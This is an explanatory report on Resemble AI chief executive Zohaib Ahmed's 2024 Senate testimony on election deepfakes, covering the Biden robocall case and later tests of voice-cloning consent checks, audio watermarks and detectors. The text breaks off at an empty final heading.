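# Zohaib Ahmed's 2024 testimony to Congress on AI voice cloning

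## The hearing and the events that led to it

Zohaib Ahmed is the chief executive and co-founder of Resemble AI, a California company that sells voice cloning, which uses AI and a sample of a person's voice to generate new speech that sounds like them. On 16 April 2024 he testified before the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The hearing, "Oversight of AI: Election Deepfakes", dealt with AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images and video that pass as real. Three months earlier, thousands of voters in New Hampshire had received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's presidential primary.

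The senators were asking a seller of voice cloning how to regulate it, which was reasonable because few people outside such companies know how the tools work or which safeguards are practical. But Ahmed's company also sold two of the remedies he recommended, and a law requiring either would have brought it customers. One was the audio watermark, data hidden in a sound file that software can read to tell where the file came from. The other was deepfake detection, which estimates from a recording alone how likely it is to be AI-generated.

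People sometimes confuse this appearance with a House Judiciary Committee hearing on AI and crime. The transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation* (2025), dates that hearing to 16 July 2025 and lists the witnesses as Andrew Bowne, Zara Perumal, Cody Venzke and Ari Redbord. No record of Ahmed testifying to the House in July 2024 has turned up.

### How a voice is cloned

In the official transcript of the Senate hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025), Ahmed says a voice can be cloned from a few minutes of audio, or even seconds. Such a short sample is enough because the system learns to produce speech long before it receives the sample.

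Developers first train a model on recordings of many speakers. Rijul Gupta, another witness, spoke of millions of identities and massive amounts of computing. The model learns how written words map onto sounds and how voices differ. Gupta showed the senators a yellow and blue graph as an example of what a model "sees" when it learns from a voice, since it does not work on sound directly. Such graphs are usually spectrograms, which plot how much energy a sound has at each pitch over time.

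When a customer uploads a voice sample, a typical system converts it into a list of numbers that describe the voice's distinctive features. The customer then types a script. The model uses the script and the numbers to generate a new spectrogram, which another program turns into audio. Nearly all the cost and expertise goes into training the model, which the company does beforehand, so someone with no technical background can quickly make a convincing clone.

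Ahmed, a software engineer, worked at BlackBerry, the travel site Hipmunk and the headset maker Magic Leap before co-founding Resemble AI in 2019, according to *Zohaib Ahmed*, a biography from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. By April 2024 the company was producing AI voices for media companies, game studios, telecom companies and individual content creators. It also had a watermark for generated speech, a detector that anyone could use for free, and a speaker identification model that it used to check that people had agreed to have their voices cloned by its customers.

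### The fake Biden robocall

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the fullest account of the New Hampshire call. In it, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone and broadcast companies, fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible for the call. Kramer says he has worked on campaigns in 38 states.

On Friday 19 January 2024, Kramer asked a robocall company, Voice Broadcasting, to make about 25,000 calls that Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning, he emailed a script to an acquaintance skilled with AI tools. By 10:13 he had two finished versions in Biden's voice. The acquaintance had made them with software from ElevenLabs, another voice-cloning company, and received $150 from Kramer's father. The FCC did not name the acquaintance, but Ramer (2024), of the Associated Press, identified him as Paul Carpenter, a magician.

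Kramer had put the word "malarkey" in the script because Biden was known for using it. After some complaints about Republicans, listeners heard, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." Voting in a primary does not use up anyone's vote in the general election.

The calls also displayed a false, or "spoofed", phone number. Kramer wanted a local number because people are more likely to answer one, and he chose that of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. She was also treasurer of a political action committee that was asking Democrats to write in Biden's name, as he was not on the New Hampshire ballot. Kramer found her number in the committee's federal filings. With his permission, Voice Broadcasting added a line to the message inviting people to call that number if they wanted no more calls.

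The calls were due to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening, two days before the primary. The first puzzled recipient rang her at about 6:17, and she had received ten more calls by eight o'clock. One woman told her that President Biden had just called. On Monday morning she reported this to the state attorney general, whose office opened an investigation. The national press was already in town for the primary, and state officials used the coverage to tell voters that the call was illegal and that they should ignore it.

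At the April hearing, the attorney general's estimate was still 5,000 to 25,000 calls. In February, one of the companies that carried the calls had already given the FCC an exact count of 9,581. The last call was at 7:12 p.m.

A phone industry group that tracks illegal calls traced Kramer's to Lingo Telecom, the company that first put them on the network, although he had told Carpenter that the spoofed number made them untraceable. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, which led investigators to Voice Broadcasting and Kramer. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls, and New Hampshire sent a similar order to Life. Carpenter told his story to NBC News on 23 February, and three days later Kramer admitted that he was behind the calls.

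Kramer said he had meant the calls as a warning about AI, but that is hard to reconcile with what he did at the time. He texted Carpenter a news story about the calls with the comment "shhhhhhh" and kept quiet for a month, until Carpenter exposed him. Kramer had also worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden in the primary. The Phillips campaign denied any part in the scheme, and Kramer said the campaign had known nothing about it.

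### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

While investigators were still tracing the calls, the FCC settled whether robocall law covered AI-generated voices, a question the calls had made urgent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024 the commissioners unanimously confirmed that this phrase covers voices generated by AI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the ruling brought AI calls under the existing rules, so a caller generally needs the recipient's prior consent and the message has to identify who is calling.

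The ruling did not ban AI voices, and it made little difference to Kramer's call, which was prerecorded and so fell under the 1991 law whether the voice was human or AI-generated. It matters more for AI that speaks live on the phone, which the law's wording on prerecorded calls does not cover.

In August 2024 the FCC went further and proposed that callers disclose an AI voice at the start of the call. It was still working on AI rules when Donald Trump won the presidency that November, and has since leaned towards loosening regulation, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The 2024 ruling has also come under pressure. Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) described a conservative group's request to relax the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices. Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) identified the group as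 Club for Growth and said it wanted permission to call cellphones without prior consent. The small news site also cited an FCC spokesperson's statement to Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request.

### Fines, a trial and a lawsuit

Ahmed testified before any of the penalties were imposed. New Hampshire announced criminal charges against Kramer in May 2024, and the FCC fined him $6 million in September. FCC staff had checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls. The commissioners set a base penalty of $1,000 for each of those, then doubled it because they judged his conduct deliberate, harmful and egregious. The fine was for spoofing the phone number. The Truth in Caller ID Act prohibits transmitting false caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm, and the FCC used the cloned voice mainly as evidence of that intent. Lingo settled separately for $1 million and agreed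 to vet its customers more carefully.

Kramer has refused to pay, and collecting from him may have become harder. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue such fines but required the option of a jury trial before the government can enforce them, according to *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Kramer never answered the FCC's charges, so he may still get to contest them before a jury.

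Steve Kramer, who admitted arranging the fake Biden robocalls, stood trial in June 2025 on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported that jurors acquitted him of all 22 counts on 13 June. He argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because New Hampshire had held the primary in defiance of the Democratic National Committee, which made it effectively a straw poll. He also repeated his claim that he had meant the calls as a wake-up call about AI, and described the stunt as "my one good deed this year".

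Kramer lost the civil case. The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan group that promotes voting, had sued in March 2024 together with three voters who got the call. The three companies settled, but Kramer never responded, so the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment, in which a court takes the factual claims against an absent defendant as true. In the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge recommended granting it, reasoning that the acquittal did not prevent this because a civil claim needs a lower standard of proof. Each voter was due $500 under the federal robocall law and $2,000 under two state election laws, tripled to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. The court entered judgment on 21 November 2025 and barred him from running such a scheme nationwide. Kramer told reporters that he would not pay this judgment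 either.

The outcome looks like a fairly weak precedent, although the League of Women Voters called it "critical". Nobody argued Kramer's side, and the magistrate judge assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the section of the Voting Rights Act at issue, a point on which other courts disagree. Only the companies that carried the calls are known to have accepted a penalty.

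### The other witnesses

Ahmed shared the panel with three other witnesses. Ben Colman was co-founder and chief executive of Reality Defender, a New York company that detects deepfakes for businesses and governments. Gupta was founder and chief executive of Deep Media, a detection company in Oakland, California, that also builds deepfake generators, which it keeps in-house and uses to train its detectors. David Scanlan, a Republican, was New Hampshire's secretary of state, the official in charge of its elections, and had previously been the deputy for 20 years. He was the only witness who did not run a company selling tools against deepfakes, and his testimony was noticeably calmer than the others'.

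Scanlan told the senators that the robocall did not seem to have affected the primary. Both Republican and Democratic turnout had broken records. When Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, objected that nobody could know how many people would have voted without the calls, Scanlan agreed. Blumenthal was right, since record turnout does not rule out that the calls kept a few hundred people at home. There is a little evidence on how convincing the clone was, and it is mixed. All three voters in the civil case realised that the caller was not Biden, and all three voted, but the woman who rang the spoofed number apparently believed she had heard from the president.

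He also called the robocall "kind of primitive", and pointed out that a human impressionist could have recorded the same message. Every law that the authorities and the plaintiffs used against Kramer would have applied equally to a recording by a good mimic. Scanlan was worried by how easily a member of the public with little experience of AI had made the recording. He also worried about what the same person might do with video, such as showing a candidate in a compromising situation that never happened or an election official giving false instructions.

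He was cautious about remedies. He supported a federal role, possibly including criminal penalties, for deception on a national scale, but wanted state prosecutors to handle local cases. He emphasized voter education, led by the states because each runs its elections differently, with federal help to keep the message uniform. He wanted this education to go beyond warnings about deepfakes and teach voters how elections work and what checks protect their ballots, because one serious breakdown, or even the appearance of one, could destroy their confidence in the results.

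Mazie Hirono, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, said voters usually hear about a fake at a press conference afterwards, and she asked whether states were warning them beforehand. Scanlan replied that New Hampshire was trying to raise awareness and that he was not sure it could do more. He said he did not know how to stop a realistic deepfake while it was still spreading.

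## What Ahmed told the senators, and how the panel answered

Ahmed began with a listening test. He played four clips of a colleague's voice, three of them AI-generated, and let the room guess before revealing that the second was real. He said that people have heard Biden so often that they can pick up on nuances, but the senators did not know this colleague. Colman then played three clips, all fake, that he had prepared with Blumenthal's office.

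Nobody counted the guesses, so neither test measured how well people can spot a clone. In a University College London experiment cited by the fact-checkers Full Fact (2023), people detected altered speech 73% of the time. They did better than guessing but missed about one fake in four.

### The threats he described

The hearing was about elections, but Ahmed also talked about fraud. His company published reports on deepfake incidents and had just analysed one at LastPass, which makes a password manager. Kosak (2024) gave LastPass's own account in *Attempted Audio Deepfake Call Targets LastPass Employee*, six days before the hearing. Someone posing as the chief executive had contacted an employee on WhatsApp with calls, texts and at least one voicemail in a cloned voice. The employee, who found the channel odd and the urgency suspicious, ignored the messages and reported them, and LastPass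 lost nothing.

The attempt showed that criminals were using voice clones against companies and that ordinary caution could defeat one. In his report, *LastPass CEO Audio Deepfake Incident* (2024), Ahmed praised the employee's vigilance and then explained how his company's detector could have caught the fake.

In his written statement for the hearing, *Written Testimony of Zohaib Ahmed* (2024), Ahmed also described fraudsters who use cloned voices to impersonate people on phone calls. He wrote that telecom companies could run his detector on calls and screen the suspicious ones more closely. He gave no figures for how often this kind of fraud happened.

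Ahmed and his company gave fraud more attention elsewhere in early 2024. In *RFI Related to NIST AI Executive order*, its comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Resemble AI listed identity theft, scams, damaged reputations and stolen commercial voices alongside misinformation, and argued that remedies after the fact come too late. In May, Ahmed joined a panel on voice-cloning scams at ITIF's Center for Data Innovation. Omaar (2024), in *How Can Policymakers Address AI Voice-Cloning Scams?*, introduced the topic with "virtual kidnapping", in which a caller demands a ransom for a relative who is not in danger. The scam is old, but a clone made from recordings posted online lets the victim hear the relative's voice.

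The evidence of harm was stronger for fraud than for elections. Nobody could show that the Biden robocall had changed the vote, but Kosak mentioned a finance worker in Hong Kong who sent fraudsters $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake.

Ahmed's last example was a deepfake of Keir Starmer, then Britain's opposition leader, berating his staff. He told the senators it had given voters a false impression. He also repeated Gupta's worry that people surrounded by fakes stop knowing what is real. Gupta considered this a bigger threat than the fakes themselves, because a politician caught on a genuine recording could call it a deepfake.

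### The consent clip

Resemble AI's first safeguard applies before it creates a clone. The customer uploads samples of the voice and a consent clip, a recording of the same voice reading set sentences. A speaker identification model compares the two, and the customer cannot create the clone if the voices do not match. Someone who has only collected a politician's speeches will not have a recording of the politician reading the set sentences.

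Ahmed told the senators that this left "no way" for anyone to upload a stranger's audio and clone it. His company, Resemble AI, had been more cautious four months earlier in *Neural Speech Watermarker* (2023). There it acknowledged that a customer might fake the consent clip, although that customer "must already have access to deep-faking tools", and called the clip a start that "no longer is enough".

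A company's consent check protects people only from that company's customers. Blumenthal pointed out that most voice-cloning tools did not require the consent of the person being cloned, so an impostor whom Resemble AI turned away could go to another service.

### How PerTh hides data in speech

The company's second safeguard is a watermark called PerTh, short for "Perceptual" and "Threshold". One part of the system writes data into the speech that Resemble AI generates, and another part reads it later.

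PerTh relies on auditory masking, the ear's failure to notice a quiet sound close in pitch and time to a louder one. The system finds places where the speech would mask a faint extra sound and hides the data there. It uses the frequencies most common in speech, so filtering them out also damages the voice. It also spreads the data through the whole clip, so any fragment with speech in it should be enough to identify the source.

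Compression threatens this method because MP3 files save space partly by discarding sounds that masking makes inaudible. During training, Resemble AI added noise to the marked audio, stretched it or shifted it in time before the decoder tried to read it, so the system learned to write data that survived such damage. The company reported recovering nearly 100% of the data after resampling, re-encoding and similar changes.

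Those mostly happen to a file as people edit and share it. Deliberate removal is harder to resist. Gupta (2024) warned in *Questions for the Record*, his company's written answers after the hearing, that developers can train deepfake software to identify and remove watermarks. Ahmed had told the senators that removing PerTh was "very difficult". Resemble AI still says so on its current product page, *PerTh Watermarker*, but adds that no watermark is "unconditionally unremovable".

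Ahmed also stressed his claim that PerTh persists through model training. If a developer trains a speech model on watermarked recordings, he said, the model's output will carry the watermark and show where the training data came from. Resemble AI had presented this to customers as protection against copyright infringement. Ahmed told the senators it could also spare companies from locking up their data, as Reddit and Twitter were doing. Tracing training data would help less with an election fake, because knowing whose recordings trained a model does not reveal who used it to make the fake.

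### Resemble Detect and the 98 percent

PerTh can identify only speech that carries the mark. For other recordings, Ahmed offered Resemble Detect, which his company had launched in July 2023. This neural network is trained to tell real audio from fake by detecting artifacts, the small and often inaudible traces left by generating or editing sound. Speech Technology's *Resemble AI Launches Detector, a Deepfake Identifier* describes the output as a number from 0 to 1, the likelihood that the recording is fake.

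In his written statement, Ahmed claimed "up to 98% accuracy". At the hearing he said that the model "has 98 percent accuracy", and he left out "up to" again three days later in *Resemble AI at US Senate* (2024), a post on the company's blog. The omission matters because Voicebot (2023) had already reported him saying that accuracy fell to 87% when Detect had never encountered the voice or track. He did not give the senators the lower figure or the reason for it, though a newly released election fake is a track the detector has never encountered.

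Two detection companies differed in how certain they were that the Starmer recording was fake. The clip appeared on X in October 2023, on the opening day of the Labour Party conference, and soon had more than a million views. In *Political Deepfake* (2023), Ahmed reported that Detect had rated it 100% likely to be fake. Colman's company, working from a copy of a copy, rated it 75% likely. Colman told The Record, in *UK opposition leader targeted by AI-generated fake audio smear*, that his company would never give a definitive verdict without knowing the truth.

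Full Fact found no evidence that the recording was genuine, but could not establish whether it was AI-generated, edited in some other way or the work of an impressionist. An audio specialist who examined it found no AI glitches, and some of his tests suggested it was real. The Record understood that British government analysis had confirmed it as fake. The recording was probably fake, but Ahmed presented it to the senators as an established deepfake.

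Colman said at the hearing that his detector might give one recording a confidence score of 95% and another 62%, and that he wanted platforms to treat the score as one signal among many. Reporting a score is more candid than giving a flat verdict, but it is in tension with his main request, that Congress mandate the removal of dangerous deepfakes "with complete and total urgency" (Colman, 2024). He did not say what score should trigger removal, or whether 75% would have been enough for the Starmer clip.

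### What he wanted Congress to do

Ahmed supported a law requiring clear labels on AI-generated election content, similar to the disclaimers at the end of political ads. Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who had written bills on labels and deepfakes, thought labels suited some uses of AI but not a convincing fake of a candidate. She said viewers might not notice a small label, and she wanted platforms to take such fakes down.

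He also proposed a public database of all AI-generated election content, where voters could look up its origin. Campaigns that used AI openly, for example to translate a speech, might well register their content, but someone like Kramer would not. When Blumenthal asked him to expand on the idea, Ahmed instead described a catalogue of known attacks that would teach people how deepfakes work. That seems more achievable, since it does not depend on the attackers' cooperation. Gupta said that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already working on it.

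His most ambitious proposal was to watermark all election-related audio, including ads, campaign messages and candidates' public statements. The mark would be a "tamper-evident seal", and voters could check a suspicious recording by uploading it to an app or website. Resemble AI uses its PerTh watermark to identify speech as AI-generated, whereas a watermark on a candidate's speech would indicate that the recording was authentic.

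Software could keep the two uses apart by storing different data in each. But if the watermark persists through training, a model trained on a candidate's watermarked speeches might produce fakes that carry the seal, and Ahmed did not address this. A missing seal would also be hard to interpret. A genuine recording made secretly at a private fundraiser would not have one, so the candidate could use its absence to dismiss the recording. Gupta said such watermarks work only if people apply them consistently to authentic media, which requires widespread adoption and a common standard.

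To support the plan, Ahmed asked for a programme to certify watermarks and for regular stress tests by independent security experts. This was one of his better suggestions, because neither voters nor campaigns can judge a watermark for themselves, and the performance figures he gave came from his own company.

Ahmed also wanted detection built into widely used platforms, much as phones now filter spam, and at the hearing he spoke of "enforcing" its use. His model was YouTube's handling of piracy. He said that anyone who tries to upload an NFL game will not get past the upload screen because the broadcast carries a watermark, and that the law adds strict penalties. Colman also cited YouTube, saying it already checked uploads for violence, images of child abuse and the latest Drake song, so a scan for AI would be "just another check".

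The comparison is weaker than it sounds because YouTube's main copyright system, Content ID, compares uploads with reference copies that rights holders supply. A new deepfake has no reference copy, so this method could only block reposts of fakes that someone had already identified. To catch a new one, a platform would need a detector that estimates whether each recording is fake.

Even a very accurate detector would then wrongly flag many real recordings as fake. Suppose a platform checked 10,000 recordings, of which 100 were fake, and the detector correctly classified 98% of both the fake and the real ones. It would catch 98 fakes but also flag 198 real recordings, so about two in three warnings would be wrong. At 87% accuracy, it would catch 87 fakes and flag 1,287 real recordings. Gupta was the only witness to stress this problem. He called his company's error rates "very, very low" but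 gave no numbers.

Platforms also cannot scan everything. Gupta pointed out that services such as WhatsApp, where the LastPass fake arrived, encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, doubted that platforms would do the job properly. He said they already claimed to be doing their best against images of child abuse and were still overrun with them. He wanted people to be able to sue, because he said the threat of a billion-dollar verdict would get companies to adopt new technology.

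The rest of Ahmed's list drew little discussion. He proposed voter education, exercises in which one team inside an organisation makes a deepfake and another tries to catch it, and a national task force of companies, officials, academics and civil society groups. He also wanted strict penalties for malicious use of AI in elections, including fines and the loss of broadcasting licences for outlets that knowingly spread AI-generated misinformation. The licence penalty could apply to radio and television stations, but not to the social media accounts that had spread the Starmer clip.

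### The argument over provenance

Colman objected to relying at all on provenance, a record of where a piece of media came from. A watermark is "either there or it's not", he said, and relying on watermarks means assuming that everyone will follow the same rules. People who want to deceive voters can choose software that adds no mark.

Blumenthal then asked Ahmed whether technology could be used to trace the culprits, which might deter others. Ahmed answered that this was exactly how he thought about watermarking. He said the attackers of the time were unsophisticated and used websites or apps from Apple's store rather than writing code, so the place to start was with the companies that made the generators. "I think we need to hold a lot of generative companies accountable," he said.

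This was a good answer for 2024. The robocall fits his description, since Carpenter made it with a commercial service, and a watermark could have linked the recording to that service without help from the phone companies. For tracing to work generally, though, every major voice-cloning company would need to add a watermark that investigators could read, because PerTh can show only whether a clip came from Resemble AI.

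Colman called the proposals "a fantastic start" but repeated his objection that someone could download and alter open-source software, and a foreign government could ignore the rules or hack them. The resulting fakes might carry no watermark, or a false one that gave listeners unwarranted confidence. Colman's point applies to determined attackers and Ahmed's to casual ones, so the value of compulsory watermarks depends largely on how many people would switch to unmarked tools once the convenient ones could be traced.

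Gupta wanted to use several defences at once, because each has gaps that another may cover. He listed metadata, watermarks, cryptographic hashing, AI detection and "AI poisoning", which alters a photo before someone posts it so that software for making fake nudes produces unusable results. In his written answers, he acknowledged that anyone can strip metadata from a file and that some genuine recordings never had any. He also noted that a hash, a short code computed from a file, changes even when someone only compresses the file, and is useful only with a trusted database of originals to compare it against.

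Gupta was less consistent about watermarks. At the hearing he said, within moments, that watermarking "really doesn't solve that much of a problem" and that invisible watermarking was really important. PerTh is an invisible watermark, so part of his disagreement with Ahmed may have been about terminology. Gupta also said that detection, his own product, was not enough by itself.

### What the company stood to gain

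Ahmed did little to separate his recommendations from the products his company sold. In his written statement, he advocated watermarking technology "such as our Neural Speech Watermarker", meaning PerTh, and proposed that all election audio "be watermarked using this technology". Holding voice-cloning companies accountable would have imposed costs on Resemble AI too, but it already had a consent check, a watermark and a detector. Rivals without these tools would have had to build or buy them.

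Other witnesses also supported regulation that could benefit their companies. Colman told Hawley, "We need regulations to require the platforms themselves to use us." Gupta hoped that good legislation would let the AI industry grow safely so that "we can all get rich".

Ahmed's advice could still be sound, and some of it had little to do with sales. Voter education and criminal penalties don't require Resemble AI's software, and independent stress tests could have embarrassed the company. But the senators heard about watermarks and detectors mainly from people who sold them, and the witnesses tended to doubt one another's products. Colman, who sold detection but not watermarks, was the firmest critic of watermarks.

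Ahmed's support for regulation was also stronger at the hearing than in his company's comments to NIST. In those comments, Resemble AI had proposed its watermark, detector and detection dashboard as the framework for preventing misuse. It said regulation "may help" to overcome resistance from other voice-cloning companies, but called "proactive self-governance" the most promising path.

After the hearing, Klobuchar asked Ahmed in writing whether he agreed that the country could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments or a patchwork of state laws. In his reply, *Questions for the Record* (2024), he endorsed a labelling law, the public database and voter education, and recommended his free detector. He did not say whether voluntary commitments were enough.

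## How his claims have held up since 2024

Ahmed gave the senators no figures for voice-cloning fraud. The FBI did not count AI scams separately at the time and published its first total in April 2026. People filed 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025 and reported losing $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

### Fraud and elections

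The FBI's $893 million total includes losses to scams that used AI to make fake social media profiles, identity documents and videos, as well as cloned voices. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, according to SecureWorld's article *FBI*. The remaining $261 million covers every other kind of AI scam, including the calls from a supposed relative in distress that AARP, which represents older Americans, highlighted. Older adults lost $352 million of the total.

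The true losses are probably higher, because the FBI could count only the cases in which victims noticed AI and mentioned it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the bureau acknowledged its numbers might be too low. Even so, $893 million is only about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all cybercrime that year. The figure also doesn't show how much AI fraud has grown since the hearing, because there is no earlier total to compare it to.

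Some forecasts are far higher. The consulting firm Deloitte expects generative AI to enable up to $40 billion of fraud a year in the United States by 2027, a forecast that Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire quoted in a letter to ElevenLabs (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). That is nearly twice what Americans reported losing to all cybercrime in 2025. Many victims never report a loss, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the forecast looks high.

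Individual cases fit Ahmed's description better than the totals do. Hassan cited a New York man who went to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families, who said they had heard their relatives' voices. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to the same Senate subcommittee for the nonprofit Consumer Reports, includes similar stories from the group's members. One fell for a call from a "nephew" despite more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence. Another refused to believe the bank teller who told her it was a scam. What these people heard on the phone can't establish whether the voice came from software or a human mimic.

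Advances in the technology have also made such calls more dangerous. The Biden robocall was a recording, so it could not answer questions. In September 2025, researchers at NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, described tools that convert a speaker's voice into someone else's during a live conversation. The Joint Economic Committee letter quotes their conclusion that such tools are accessible to people with "even limited technical and financial means". It also cites a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, who found that people are poor at spotting voice clones. The LastPass employee ignored the fake chief executive because the channel and the urgency seemed wrong, and that kind of suspicion now looks more dependable than listening for a strange voice.

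The case for Ahmed's election warning is weaker. Brookman told the senators about an AI-generated recording from August 2024 in which Barack Obama seemed to regret that an attempt to kill Donald Trump had failed. He also cited videos on Meta's platforms that used the voices of Trump and Biden to offer cash to people who filled out an online form, which is closer to fraud than to election interference. He didn't estimate how many voters heard or believed these fakes. Two years after the hearing, Hassan's letter still cited only one election case, the New Hampshire robocall. A letter about scams needn't list every political deepfake, but one that had clearly swung a race in 2024 would have been an obvious example.

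### The consent check

Ahmed told the senators there was "no way" for anyone to upload a stranger's audio to Resemble AI and clone it. Consumer Reports tested a version of that claim in a study published in March 2025. Its researchers picked six free or cheap voice-cloning services with a range of safeguards and tried to clone a colleague's voice from audio anyone could find online.

Consumer Reports easily cloned voices with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only asked customers to tick a box or give a similar assurance that they had the right to clone the voice. This was more than a year after Carpenter had used ElevenLabs' software to clone Biden's voice. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that the four companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. In June 2024, the news outlet Proof had looked at eight services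 and found that most made little or no attempt to check consent.

Resemble AI did better than these four, but it did not live up to Ahmed's "no way". It required a recording made in real time for a customer's first clone, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). The testers got past this by playing recorded audio, according to Gülen's *Consumer Reports* (2025), an article for the technology site Dataconomy. Ahmed's statement holds up only if taken literally, because it was about uploading and the service did refuse a simple upload.

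It is less clear why the consent clip did not stop them, since an old recording would not contain the required sentences. Brookman told the senators that Resemble AI and Descript, the sixth service, made customers speak a specific phrase, which is closer to Ahmed's account than to the press reports. Resemble AI may have applied different checks to different kinds of account. A set phrase is not secure either. Consumer Reports noted that a customer could get past Descript's check by cloning the consent statement with another company's tool, and Resemble AI had admitted the same weakness in 2023.

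The study supports Ahmed's advice more than it supports his product. Consumer Reports recommended that companies make speakers read a unique script, watermark the audio they generate and offer a tool that recognises it. It also wanted them to take customers' credit card details so that investigators could trace a fake to a person. Its other recommendations were to block phrases common in scams and prevent unauthorised clones of political figures. A working block on Biden's voice would have made Carpenter use another service. ElevenLabs now has a "no-go voices" policy meant to block clones of certain public figures.

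### How well PerTh survives

At the hearing, Ahmed called his company's watermark "very difficult" to remove. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it and five other watermarks for *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement*. They used 200 clips of people reading English aloud and set each detector so that it wrongly flagged no more than 1% of unmarked clips.

The detector found the PerTh watermark in at least 99.5% of untouched clips and in 86.5% after the researchers added moderate noise. The rate was 60% after one pass through an AI-based compression program. Resemble AI had reported nearly 100% for re-encoding and similar changes, although it may have meant more conventional compression. Under the harshest processing, the detector found PerTh in at most 1.5% of clips. The researchers assumed an attacker with a single marked file and no knowledge of the watermark,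 so removing it is no longer "very difficult".

The harshest processing left the speech sounding clean but changed the speaker's voice somewhat, which is a drawback for an attacker trying to sound like a particular politician. This offers PerTh only limited protection, because a less drastic treatment also cut detection to 4% or below.

PerTh's competitors have similar problems. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine other watermarks against 22 types of distortion in 109 settings. The distortions included both ordinary handling of audio and deliberate attacks, and none of the nine watermarks withstood them all.

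Wen and colleagues also point out that nobody can repair a watermark in recordings that are already in circulation. This complicates Ahmed's proposal to certify watermarks and have outside experts stress-test them regularly. The tests could reveal that a certified watermark had stopped working, and the company could improve the next version, but recordings of a candidate's old speeches would keep the broken one. His call for independent testing still looks right, because PerTh may not have had any. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) still found no peer-reviewed evaluation of it in October 2026.

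They also report that the version of PerTh they examined, which Resemble AI has published as an open software library, carries no data, such as a customer number or date. Its detector can only report that the mark is present. Ahmed had told Blumenthal that watermarks could help to find culprits. With this version, investigators could learn that someone had used software containing PerTh, but they would still have to work out who.

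### Whether the mark persists through training

Ahmed's boldest technical claim was that a speech model trained on watermarked recordings will reproduce the watermark. Researchers call this property radioactivity, and outside studies show that some watermarks have it. Wen and colleagues trained speech models on audio marked with seven schemes. Only one watermark, Timbre, survived in the models' output, where it could be detected with about 100% accuracy. Its designers had built it specifically to detect voice cloning.

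A watermark that works with one model may not work with another. *LambdaMark* (2026) reports that an earlier watermark, AudioMarkNet, worked perfectly on one speech model with one set of recordings but failed on the other models tested. The paper's new watermark persisted in all three models its developers tried. There is also some evidence that watermarks can persist in music models. In *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024), a model trained on marked music produced the mark more often and more strongly than one trained on clean music.

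None of these results concerns PerTh. They make Ahmed's claim plausible, but most marks in the seven-way test did poorly, which is a reason to test PerTh itself. Even if PerTh does persist, a developer could not use a mark that carries no data to identify whose recordings had gone into the model.

Ahmed recommended the same watermarking technology for tracing training data and for marking candidates' speeches as genuine, but these uses conflict. Tracing works only if the watermark survives when a model is trained on marked audio. If PerTh survives training, it could also appear in fakes, which would make it less suitable as proof that a speech is genuine.

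### Chatterbox and the unmarked fake

Colman objected at the hearing that someone could download open-source software and alter it. Ahmed's own company has since released software of this kind, an open text-to-speech model called Chatterbox. Zhong and colleagues describe it as widely used, with PerTh on by default.

The default is useful because most people don't change default settings. But people who run an open model on their own computers can change the software, and the consent check on Resemble AI's website does not apply to them.

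Publishing PerTh itself as an open library creates a different risk, because anyone can use it to watermark any recording, including a real one. A politician caught on tape could have an ally circulate a watermarked copy, then cite the watermark as proof that the recording was AI-generated. In *VoxWatermark*, Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that forged watermarks could be used in this way to frame innocent people.

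The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. For systems on the market before August 2026, the obligation took effect on 2 December 2026. The law does not name a technique, so companies can choose their own. Kazempourradi and colleagues report that in September 2026 the list of approved methods for C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media came from, contained 44 watermarks.

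An investigator with a suspicious recording would then need to know which of these watermarks to look for. A universal detector would help, but Sedaghati and colleagues found that current ones are not good enough. They trained detectors on six audio watermarks and tested them on three unfamiliar ones, using recordings in other languages and accents. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing, the better detector fell from 88 on familiar material to about 63, and to about 54 after ordinary distortions such as background noise. PerTh was in their collection of recordings but not in this test.

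Even a perfect universal detector could not tell an unmarked fake from a genuine recording, so Colman's objection would still stand.

### False alarms on phone calls

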